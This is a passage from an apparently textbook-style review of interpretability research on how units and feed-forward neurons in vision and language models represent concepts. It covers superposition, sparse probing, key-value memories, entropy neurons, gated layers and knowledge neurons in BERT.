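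Most combinations of units could be small. Fong and Vedaldi retrained the combinations using only the most heavily weighted of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For marking where a concept appears in an image, performance peaked on average at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For deciding whether an image shows the concept at all, scenes needed about 15 units and most other kinds of concept about 50. Combining units helped networks trained without human labels more than networks trained with labels, which suggests that networks trained without labels spread these concepts across more units.

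The rotation test left open whether some combination of units matches a concept better than any single unit. These results show that, for most concepts, one does. But the network may not use the combination as one feature. A 16-unit combination for "dog" might join units for muzzles, paws and fur, each with its own clear meaning. In Fong and Vedaldi's classifiers, the weights for "dog" were most similar to those for "muzzle" and "paw", which fits this reading.

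Fong and Vedaldi's evidence on whether units serve several concepts is weaker. About 15 per cent of the units in the first layer were each the best unit for at least 20 concepts. But that layer has only one unit for every 10.7 concepts, so some sharing is unavoidable on this measure. In the last layer, unit 66 was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it served several concepts without being polysemantic. Fong and Vedaldi noted that concepts sharing a unit often have something in common, whether or not people have a word for it.

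### The argument for superposition

Fong and Vedaldi expected distribution because a layer has far fewer units than the concepts that a complex scene may contain. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a theory on this imbalance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A network represents features as directions. When several features are present, the layer's activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.
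2. There are more useful features than units, and some features are more useful than others.
3. Most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, and few places in a photograph contain a dog's head.
4. A space with n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.
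5. If features lie along almost perpendicular directions, each feature that is present also looks like a faint trace of others. A nonlinearity can remove faint traces, and sparsity makes it unlikely that many of them add up.
6. When the benefit of representing extra features exceeds the cost of this interference, training favours storing more features than there are units.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the first premise is not trivial, but they defend it on the grounds that a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum and so can pick out a direction in a single step. The second premise depends on what counts as a feature. Their working definition, which they call slightly circular, is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. This definition also makes the premise hard to check, because nobody can list a real network's features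 in advance.

A layer of two units is enough to show the role of sparsity. Suppose features A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded. The readout computes the dot product of the activations with each direction (multiplying the matching entries and adding the results) and selects the feature with the largest.

| Present | Activations | Product with A | Product with B | Product with C | Readout |
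|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | A |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | B |
| C | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | C |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | C, which is absent |

With one feature present, the readout is always right. Subtracting 0.71 from each product and applying a ReLU also removes the interference, so A alone gives 0.29, 0 and 0. But when A and B are both present, C still gets the highest value. If features vary in strength, no readout can fully correct this error, because A and B at half strength produce (0.5, 0.5), the same as C at a strength of 0.71.

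How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is present independently with a probability of one half, 57 per cent of the inputs with at least one feature contain more than one. At a probability of one in ten, the share is 10 per cent, and at one in a hundred it is 1 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would find such arrangements by themselves. The input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

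h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

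A network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are. Its error, slightly simplified, shows why:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The first sum shrinks when the network represents more features. The second measures the loss from interference, which in a linear network always cancels the benefit of an extra feature. With a ReLU and one feature present at full strength, the interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². This is zero whenever the dot product is negative and bⱼ is not positive, so features with opposite directions then add no interference loss.

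Two features can share a single dimension if h = x₁ − x₂, so that a positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they partly or fully cancel. As the sparsity S approaches 1, inputs with at most one feature present account for most of the error, so the failure matters less. As sparsity and importance vary, the best arrangement changes abruptly at certain points, from dropping a feature to having it share a dimension, or from sharing to giving it a dimension of its own.

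The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when the features are designed to be sparse. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. The compressed layer h has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are not a privileged basis, and the result concerns dimensions more than units. However, the researchers report that both monosemantic and polysemantic units can form in their toy models, and that such models can compute some functions, such as absolute values, on features in superposition.

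If real networks do work this way, their weights will mix features just as their activations do. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard this as a central problem in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model more broadly.

### Compound words and French text

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for superposition in real language models. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k units. With k = 1, the probe uses the single most informative unit, and raising k shows how much other units add. The team probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

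In "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (2023), Gurnee et al. expected to find superposition in phrases such as "social security", which a model reads as two tokens although its meaning differs from that of either word. For 21 of these compound words, they trained probes to tell the phrase from word pairs that contained only one of its words. Many single units in the early layers separated the two almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, these units were also active for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

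One unit in the smallest model, for example, was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its top examples were as misleading as those for BERT's units. In a search through ten billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

The researchers also found three units in one layer that each activated for "social security" and many other things. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed, because the three units have few other phrases in common and only "social security" activates them all. Phrases also suit superposition unusually well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of them never coincide as A and B did.

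In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found units that seemed to have a single meaning, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One unit is active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting a French unit to zero raised the error on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model and 0.2 per cent in the largest, with almost no effect on other text. The researchers did not claim to have proved that these units have only one meaning. The French unit is also active on French names in other languages, and even a search of billions of tokens could miss a second meaning that is rare enough.

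The results on compound words clearly show that units are polysemantic and that features are distributed across several units. The evidence for superposition is less direct, because nobody counted the features. Gurnee and colleagues consider it evident that models handle more phrases, names and facts than they have units. They suggest that GPT-3, which has roughly five million units, probably has information about more people than that. They also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in the early layers, as a theoretical model of superposition predicts.

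To check whether the features were just in a rotated basis, they compared the 50 most informative units with the 50 most informative of a set of random directions. The units predicted compound words better, which is evidence against an arbitrary rotation. But the units would also do better in any layer where each feature is represented more strongly in a few units than in the rest, so the result doesn't show that features outnumber units.

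Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a probe scoring better with several units than with one does not prove superposition. A model might recognise a living female footballer with three separate units, one for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe would then need all three, although each has only one meaning.

### Other explanations

A unit can have several meanings even when the network is wide enough to give every feature its own perpendicular direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on such networks. Random starting weights can still draw several features towards the same unit, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparsity can keep them there. The researchers established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

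Features could easily share a unit by chance. Suppose that 100 features each land on one of 1,000 units at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same unit. About five pairs would share a unit, while about 900 units would remain unused.

Linear mixing alone could also give units several meanings, as with the cars at (0.8, 0.6). Klindt and colleagues draw on theoretical work showing that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features only up to a linear mixture. They add that the field has lacked a principled account of why superposition arises.

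Some units may only look polysemantic because of how researchers count concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to show several concepts may share a word. Someone who treats river banks and savings banks as separate concepts would count a unit that responds to the word "bank" as polysemantic.

A loose measure can also exaggerate how common polysemantic units are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) treats a unit as polysemantic if it is among the 30 per cent most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, favourable and unfavourable film reviews from the IMDB collection shared over 60 per cent of these most active units. But two random selections of 30 per cent would already overlap by about 30 per cent, and the similarity between the two kinds of review would probably increase the overlap.

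A more recent proposal disputes that the meanings are unrelated. In *Neural networks are already clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in 2026, Cammarata argues for studying units and their circuits directly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposal as the claim that much apparent polysemanticity arises from "recursive generalization across related patterns".

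CLIP's Spider-Man unit illustrates how the proposal might work but is not evidence for it. Each thing the unit responds to is related to another, but someone who saw only a garden spider and a comic-book villain among its examples would think it had two unrelated meanings.

### Telling the explanations apart

Superposition needs the most evidence because it is a claim about how many features a layer represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* states that to establish it, researchers must recover more features than the layer has units, using a stated method of reading them out. Labels for individual units cannot show this. Sparse autoencoders produce long lists of candidate features, but the researcher chooses the length of the list, so its length alone proves little.

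Another test is to train the same kind of network with more units on the same data. If a shortage of units causes the mixing, polysemantic units should become rare once there are enough units for all the features. If the cause is chance, some should remain, though fewer as the layer widens. Doubling the 1,000 units in the example would halve the expected number of shared pairs. If the cause is that units generalise across related patterns, there is no obvious reason why a wider layer would stop this.

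Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of model sizes comes closest to this test, but its results were mixed. Some features got their own units only in larger models, and many did not change. Others split into more specific features. For example, a small model has a single unit for capital letters, while a large one may have separate units for capitals in abbreviations, Python constants and online shouting. Larger models also learn more features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more units.

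Training the same network again from different random weights would also help distinguish these explanations. If chance put cats and cars on one unit, cats should share a unit with something else in the next network. Superposition also allows the combinations to vary, but it should favour features that rarely occur together. Gurnee and colleagues note that toy models tend to avoid overlap between features that often coincide. Generalisation across related patterns would produce similar combinations each time, many of them made up of things that occur together, such as Spider-Man and his enemies.

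Researchers could also examine inputs that lie between a unit's supposed meanings. If generalisation links the meanings, the inputs that activate the unit moderately strongly should form a chain from one meaning to the other. For the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cats and cars, researchers would look for a series of pictures that changes step by step from cats to cars and activates the unit throughout.

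## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Most of the evidence on units with several meanings concerns what activates them. Whether a feed-forward neuron stores an association also depends on its output weights. These would have to favour the words that tend to follow the text its input weights pick out. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that feed-forward layers in general, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, work this way.

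### The layer as a sum over neurons

Leaving out constant terms, one can write the computation of a feed-forward layer with nonlinearity f neuron by neuron:

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the layer's input vector from the residual stream, kᵢ is the vector of neuron i's input weights, and vᵢ is the vector of its output weights. Geva and colleagues call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. The neuron's activation, f(x · kᵢ), measures how well the input matches the key and sets how much of the value the neuron adds.

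Take a layer of three neurons with a ReLU, and let x = (1, 2).

| Neuron | Key | Match x · k | Activation | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The output is (2, 2). The third neuron has by far the largest value but adds nothing, because its key doesn't match the input.

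Researchers had earlier built networks with an explicit memory, which stores pairs of keys and values and looks them up in the same way, except that it uses a softmax in place of f. A softmax exponentiates each match and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. In the example, the weights would be 26, 70.5 and 3.5 per cent, and the output would be about (0.69, 0.88). Under a softmax, a better match for one key lowers the weights of all the others. A ReLU neuron's activation doesn't depend on the other neurons' matches, so hundreds can be strongly active at once, or none.

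Attention uses a softmax lookup too, but it computes its keys and values from the tokens of the current text, whereas those in a feed-forward layer are weights that stay the same for every text. According to Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber's *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out that one can read the feed-forward part as a kind of attention.

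Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) built a model based on this observation in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*. They replaced the ReLU with a softmax, removed the constant terms, and added the fixed key-value pairs to those that attention computes from the text. A single softmax covers both kinds of pair, and the model has no separate feed-forward layers. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, it reached a perplexity of 20.6 with 133 million parameters, compared with 24.0 for an established transformer with 151 million. Lower perplexity means better text prediction. A similar model that predicts text letter by letter performed poorly without the fixed pairs. Replacing the ReLU with a softmax but keeping separate feed-forward layers worked less well than the merged design.

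A network can therefore use an explicit memory in place of feed-forward layers. As Geva and colleagues remarked, this is little evidence of what the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer do.

The equation does not settle that either, because it is easy to write parts of a network as key-value memories. Irie and colleagues discuss a second way of doing so, which holds exactly for any linear layer trained by gradient descent:

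Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ · x) eₜ

W₀ holds the weights before training, and xₜ and eₜ are the input and error signal that the layer received at training step t. The keys are now past inputs and the values are past errors, with one pair per training step rather than per neuron. Irie and colleagues add that such rewritings are not unique. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity removes most of this freedom, although doubling a ReLU neuron's key and halving its value still leaves the output unchanged. Experiments are needed to determine whether the keys match recognisable kinds of text and whether the values relate to the words that follow.

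### What the keys match

Geva and colleagues studied a language model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 neurons, which makes 65,536 keys in all. They sampled ten keys per layer and examined each of the 160 as follows:

1. They cut every sentence in the training data into prefixes. "I love dogs" gives "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".
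2. They ran all the prefixes through the model and kept the 25 that activated the neuron most.
3. A graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes and described every pattern that occurred in at least three of them.
4. The student classified each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern, depending on the layer. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns became more common in layers 10 to 16. One key in the first layer matched prefixes ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 6 matched military prefixes ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 matched prefixes that were about television shows but shared little wording.

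A second experiment, which didn't rely on human judgement, supported this trend. For each of 1,600 keys, the researchers took the 50 prefixes that activated it most and removed the first token, the last token or a random one. Removing the last token changed the activation most, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers, as one would expect if keys there respond to a topic instead of a final word.

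Some of the patterns are more convincing than others. Geva and colleagues reasoned that three out of 25 random sentences would rarely share a pattern, but they describe no test on random prefixes. In the work on BERT, at least one of two annotators found a pattern in about half of the sets of random sentences. Patterns based on a loose topic are more open to this doubt than those based on exact wording. For one key in layer 5, 21 of the 25 prefixes end in "press", which can't be a coincidence. Some of these are about players pressing a button and others about reporters at a press conference, so the neuron evidently responds to the word in either sense. Three prefixes fitted no pattern, and two of those end in "switched".

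The 25 prefixes are also a tiny sample of the text that activates each neuron. Between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons are active on a typical input, so an average neuron is active on at least 10 million of the 100 million training tokens, and the annotators saw at most one in 400,000 of those cases. Precision and recall over a neuron's whole range could be as poor as they were for the supposed monarch butterfly detector. The annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns even among each key's strongest prefixes, which suggests that a key usually matches several kinds of text, though some of these patterns may overlap, as "ends in 'press'" and "about the press" do.

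### What the values promote

To find out what a neuron's value contributes to the prediction, Geva and colleagues treated it as if it were the model's final output. A language model predicts the next token by comparing the last vector in the residual stream with a vector e_w for every word w in its vocabulary. Researchers can make the same comparison with a value:

score of w = e_w · vᵢ

Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives the words that the neuron promotes most. This technique, called vocabulary projection, uses only the model's weights and needs no text.

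If a neuron stores an association, its value should promote the words that follow the text its key matches. The researchers tested this for every neuron in the model by comparing the value's top word with the word that came next in the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, agreement rose quickly, to a maximum of 3.5 per cent.

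Geva and colleagues compared this with picking a word at random from a vocabulary of about 270,000, which would be right 0.0004 per cent of the time. That baseline is very low because it ignores how common some words are. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English prose, so a layer whose values all promoted "the" might also reach 3.5 per cent. Two other findings are harder to explain by word frequency. The right word tended to rank higher in the upper layers even when it did not come first, and some neurons matched specific words. The value of neuron 881 in layer 15 has "part" as its top word, and "part" was also the next word after 92 per cent of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes, as in "owing in large part".

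The example of "part" came from the 100 values that most strongly promote their top word, nearly all of them in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these values, the top word followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. For one value that promotes "jail", the word followed only two of the 50. Some neurons therefore clearly link a phrase to the next word, but they are a minority even among the most promising candidates.

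### Predictions that no single neuron makes

The layer's output is the sum of many values, and the word that scores highest with the sum may not score highest with any of the main values in it. Suppose the vocabulary of the three-neuron example consists of A, B and C, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8).

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 adds (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | A |
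| Neuron 2 adds (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | B |
| The layer adds (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | C |

The layer promotes C, even though reading the two active neurons one at a time would suggest A or B. The geometry is the same as in the example of superposition, where the sum of two features looked like a third that was absent. The sum caused an error in that example, but here it might be how the layer reaches the right word. For example, one neuron could promote city names and another French words, and "Paris" would score well on both.

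Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 new prefixes through the model to measure how often this happens. In every layer, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its neurons in at least about 68 per cent of cases. This count is strict because it compares the layer with all 4,096 values, including those of inactive neurons. The toy example would not qualify, since its inactive third value also favours C. When a neuron did agree with the layer, the word was often a very common one such as "the" or "of" (60 per cent of cases), or the prefix was shorter than five tokens (43 per cent). They suggest that individual neurons may store very frequent patterns directly, while most other predictions require many neurons.

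The layers combine in a similar way. In about a third of cases, the model's final choice was already the top word in the residual stream after the first few layers, and this share rose quickly from layer 10. When a feed-forward layer changed the top word, the new word was rarely the one that the layer promoted most. It was usually a third word that scored well in both the stream and the layer's output. Geva and colleagues guessed that the layer might be lowering the previous top word's score so that another candidate took its place.

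### Values that promote groups of words

A value's top word alone may be a poor guide to what the neuron promotes. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked at the top 30 words instead. They used the same Wikipedia model and GPT-2, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, and again sampled ten neurons per layer. Graduate students looked for any theme shared by at least four of the 30 words. One value in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Other values promoted units of measurement or words such as "which" and "whose".

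The researchers compared the values with random vectors of similar size and with the output of whole layers. The table shows the share of top words that belonged to a theme. The last row leaves out themes that consisted only of punctuation and very common words. Such themes made up much of what the students found in whole-layer outputs.

| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of single neurons | 55.1% | 37% |
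| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole layers | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Single values were clearly easier to read than random vectors, and they were readable in every layer, not just the upper ones. The students could assign only about half of the top words to a theme in one model and about a third in the other, though they may have missed some themes because they judged lists of isolated words and word fragments. The last row fits the earlier finding that layers combine their neurons, because the sum of several readable contributions can be hard to read.

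The students found an average of 1.5 themes per value in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2, fewer than the 3.6 patterns per key. The theme and pattern counts come from different tasks with different thresholds, so they are not strictly comparable. They leave open the possibility that a neuron responds to several kinds of text that tend to precede the same kind of word.

A neuron's contribution has a simple effect on the model's current ranking of words. If the neuron has activation a, then

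new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × exp(a · e_w · v)

If the exponent is 2 for "coffee" and 0 for "table", the odds of "coffee" against "table" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A negative exponent for "coffee" would lower the odds. The 2022 study used these exponents to test the guess about vetoes. In a 24-layer version of GPT-2, it compared words that rose to the top and stayed there with words that lost the top place, averaging the exponents from the ten largest contributions in the layer. Rising words received 1.3 on average and 8.5 from the strongest contribution. Words that lost their place received 0.1 on average, so they fell because other words rose, not because neurons were pushing them down overall.

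In the Wikipedia model, the average contributions were close to zero for both rising and falling words. Only the strongest contributions differed, at 1.2 for rising words and 0.5 for falling ones. This is weaker support for the idea that layers work by promoting words. The last few layers of both models were also an exception, because some neurons there strongly demoted the top word. Geva and colleagues traced the most extreme contributions to less than 2 per cent of the values. Some of these values promote very common words, and others in the upper layers promote words so rare that the model hardly ever outputs them.

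The researchers also tested whether the values can steer a model. They picked ten neurons in GPT-2 whose top words were harmless, such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts known to produce offensive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so it also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. When they chose ten neurons with an automatic toxicity filter instead of by reading the words, toxicity fell only to 52.7 per cent. The word lists therefore helped the researchers predict what the neurons would do. But fixing neurons at a high activation puts them in an unusual state, so the experiment does not show what these ten do in normal use. Other researchers have extended the idea by looking for "knowledge neurons" that store individual facts, or by editing a model's weights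 to change what it recalls.

### Values that later layers read

Vocabulary projection treats a value as if it acted directly on the model's output. In the first study, Geva and colleagues called this naive because it assumes that every layer represents words the same way the final layer does. They suggested that the lower layers might use a different representation, which would explain why keys and values rarely agreed there.

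A neuron in an early layer can also be useful without promoting any word. Its contribution stays in the residual stream, where the keys of later neurons match against it. If the neuron has activation a and value v, it changes the match of a later neuron with key k′ by

a (v · k′)

(This ignores the rescaling that many models apply before each layer.) Suppose v is perpendicular to every word's vector but points in the same direction as k′. Vocabulary projection would then give every word a score of zero, although the neuron would help to activate the later neuron, which might promote "Paris". Attention layers can also move the neuron's contribution to other tokens. In the transformer version of CLIP, almost all of a feed-forward unit's effect on the output passes through later layers.

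The 2022 study found readable values in early layers, which is consistent with the lack of agreement between keys and values. A value can promote a coherent list of drinks even if its key matches text unrelated to drinks. The list would correctly describe the neuron's direct effect on the output, but the neuron's main role might be to pass information to later layers. To establish that an early neuron stores an association, researchers would have to trace its effect through those layers.

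### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Vocabulary projection misses large effects of some neurons even in the final layer, where it should work best because no later neurons take a value as input. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a group of these that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so low entropy means high confidence. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, but their values barely favour any word over any other. Training penalises large weights, so it would normally shrink them if they did nothing useful.

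The explanation involves a step between the last layer and the output. The model subtracts the average entry from the final vector in the residual stream, and then divides by the standard deviation of its entries:

(x − mean(x)) / standard deviation(x)

The model next applies layer normalisation, which includes learned adjustments and keeps vectors at a similar size. It then compares the result with each word's vector to get a score for that word.

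In the smallest version of GPT-2, the vector has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the scores of words. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This leaves the rest of the vector alone but increases its standard deviation, so the normalisation step divides everything by a larger number. The scores move closer together, which makes the model less confident without changing the order of the words. Suppose three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which a softmax turns into probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

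Stolfo and colleagues tested this with two versions of mean ablation. In one, they let the normalisation step adjust to the change, which measthe neuron's total effect. In the other, they held the standard deviation at its original value, which isolates the direct effect. For 100 random neurons in the final layer, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, sometimes only a small fraction of it. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA 2 7B.

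Neuron 2378 in the final layer of GPT-2 becomes more active when a text repeats itself. Models predict repeated text very confidently because certain attention heads find the earlier occurrence and copy the word that followed. When Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100-token passages twice and capped the neuron at its average activation on the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron normally makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the error when the model is confident and wrong. Disabling the copying heads lowered its activation nearly to its level on unrepeated text, so its key seems to match a signal from those heads rather than any particular wording.

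The study also found neurons that raise or lower the score of every word according to how common it is. These do act directly on the scores, but a list of the words they promote can be misleading about their purpose. Neuron 417 in layer 23 of a Pythia model pushes down common words and pushes up rare ones. On average this moves the model's predictions closer to the ordinary frequencies of words rather than further from them, because without the neuron the model predicts common words even more often than they occur. Some of the values that Geva and colleagues found promoting rare words in the upper layers may belong to neurons of this kind, although nobody seems to have checked.

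"Memory" is a poor description of entropy neurons. They fit the equation, since each has a key, an activation and a value, and their function is interpretable. But they do not link a kind of text with the words that follow it.

### Gated layers and the two signs of a neuron

Geva and colleagues worked with layers in which each neuron has one key. Recent open models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama use gated layers, which give each neuron two sets of input weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write such a layer as

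MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and σ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. For large positive numbers σ(g) is nearly g, and for large negative ones it is nearly 0. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, g with its gate weights and u with its up weights. Its activation is

a = σ(g) · u

and it adds a times its value v to the residual stream, as before. The main change is that a can now be strongly negative. A ReLU neuron can only add its value or do nothing, whereas a gated neuron can also subtract it.

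Suppose that a neuron has gate weights (1, 0) and up weights (0, 1), and that σ(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), a common choice.

| Input | g | u | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.6 | adds the value |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.6 | subtracts the value |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | −0.4 | close to none |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | none |

The first two inputs are perpendicular, so they are no more similar than two unrelated directions, and their effects are exactly opposite. If the value raises the score of "hot" and lowers that of "cold", the first input promotes "hot" and the second promotes "cold".

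Some algebra shows which inputs a gated neuron matches. When g is large and positive, the activation is close to the product gu, and

gu = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

The first square measures how well the input matches the sum of the up and gate weights, and the second how well it matches their difference. A strongly positive activation means that the first match is better, and a strongly negative one that the second is. Since g is positive in both cases, one gated neuron behaves roughly like two ordinary ones:

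- one has the key W_up + W_gate and the value v
- the other has the key W_gate − W_up and the value −v

Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same two keys by calculating which change in the input would raise the activation fastest. They write the second key as W_up − W_gate because, for a negative activation, that change points away from the inputs that make it strongly negative. They found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common, and that g is usually positive in both cases. In three layers of a Gemma model, the average direction that strongly activated neurons responded to roughly matched the prediction. They therefore treat every neuron as two features, one for each sign. The approximation holds only for strong activations with g and u of similar size, so it is of little use for describing a neuron's weaker responses.

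Researchers who ignore the sign of a neuron's activation can misread the neuron. If they look only at its highest activations, they miss its strong negative responses. Ranking examples by absolute activation mixes positive and negative examples, so a neuron with one clear meaning per sign will look polysemantic. A neuron's average activation may be near zero even if it is often strongly active in both directions. Vocabulary projection also needs both ends of the word list, because a negative activation promotes the words that the neuron's value pushes down most.

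Splitting a neuron by sign doesn't guarantee that either half is easy to read. Neuron 7312 in layer 41 of the largest Gemma 3 model is active on "apologies" and "apology", and its value promotes "apologize", "apology" and similar words. The tokens it promotes least are "Pension" and several meaningless fragments, which suggest no theme for the negative half. The split also doesn't remove all mixed meanings. In an automated test, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the split neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to tell apart as those of features from a separately trained network, but the neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from their whole range of activation.

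## Whether single units store facts

The neuron that links "in large" to "part" stores a habit of wording. Facts are harder to pin to a neuron, because people can state the same fact in many ways and ask about it from either end. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. A neuron could be connected with this fact in at least three ways:

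- It stores the fact. Its key matches mentions of Ireland's capital, however worded, and its value supplies "Dublin".
- It helps to express the fact. For example, it might raise the scores of all city names when a sentence calls for one.
- It only correlates with the fact. It is active on sentences about Ireland's capital, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

Removing the neuron should have different effects in each case.

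| The neuron | Other wordings of the question | Related facts, such as France's capital | The reversed question: "Dublin is the capital of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| stores the fact | worse | no change | worse, unless it stores only the step from Ireland to Dublin |
| helps to express it | worse | worse | little change, as the answer is not a city |
| only correlates with it | no change | no change | no change |

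A feed-forward neuron produces an output when its input matches a pattern, and nothing in the key-value equations lets it recover the pattern from the output. A neuron could therefore store an association in one direction and still fail a test that reverses the question. Whether a one-way association counts as knowledge depends partly on how "knowledge" is defined.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

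Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind 27,738 facts in BERT, which predicts a missing word anywhere in a sentence. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. The facts covered 34 relations, with between eight and nine wordings per relation on average. For each fact, they proceeded as follows:

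1. Write the question in every available wording with the answer left blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___".
2. Give each neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer, using a technique called integrated gradients. It raises the neuron's activation at the blank from zero to its normal value w and adds up the effect on the answer's probability P:

   score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

3. For each wording, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
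4. Of these, keep only the neurons that recur in most of the wordings, starting with a threshold of 70 per cent. Neurons that respond to one wording's grammar or vocabulary should drop out.

Because only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. The method therefore selects neurons by the effect of ablating them.

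"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. That number is partly a result of the method, in which the final threshold was adjusted until the average for each relation lay between two and five. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 per cent in relative terms, so a probability of 0.50 would typically fall to about 0.36. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31 per cent. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activations had almost no effect. Some fall was to be expected, because the method selects neurons by their estimated contribution to the probability of the right answer, and most of that probability remained when they were set to zero.

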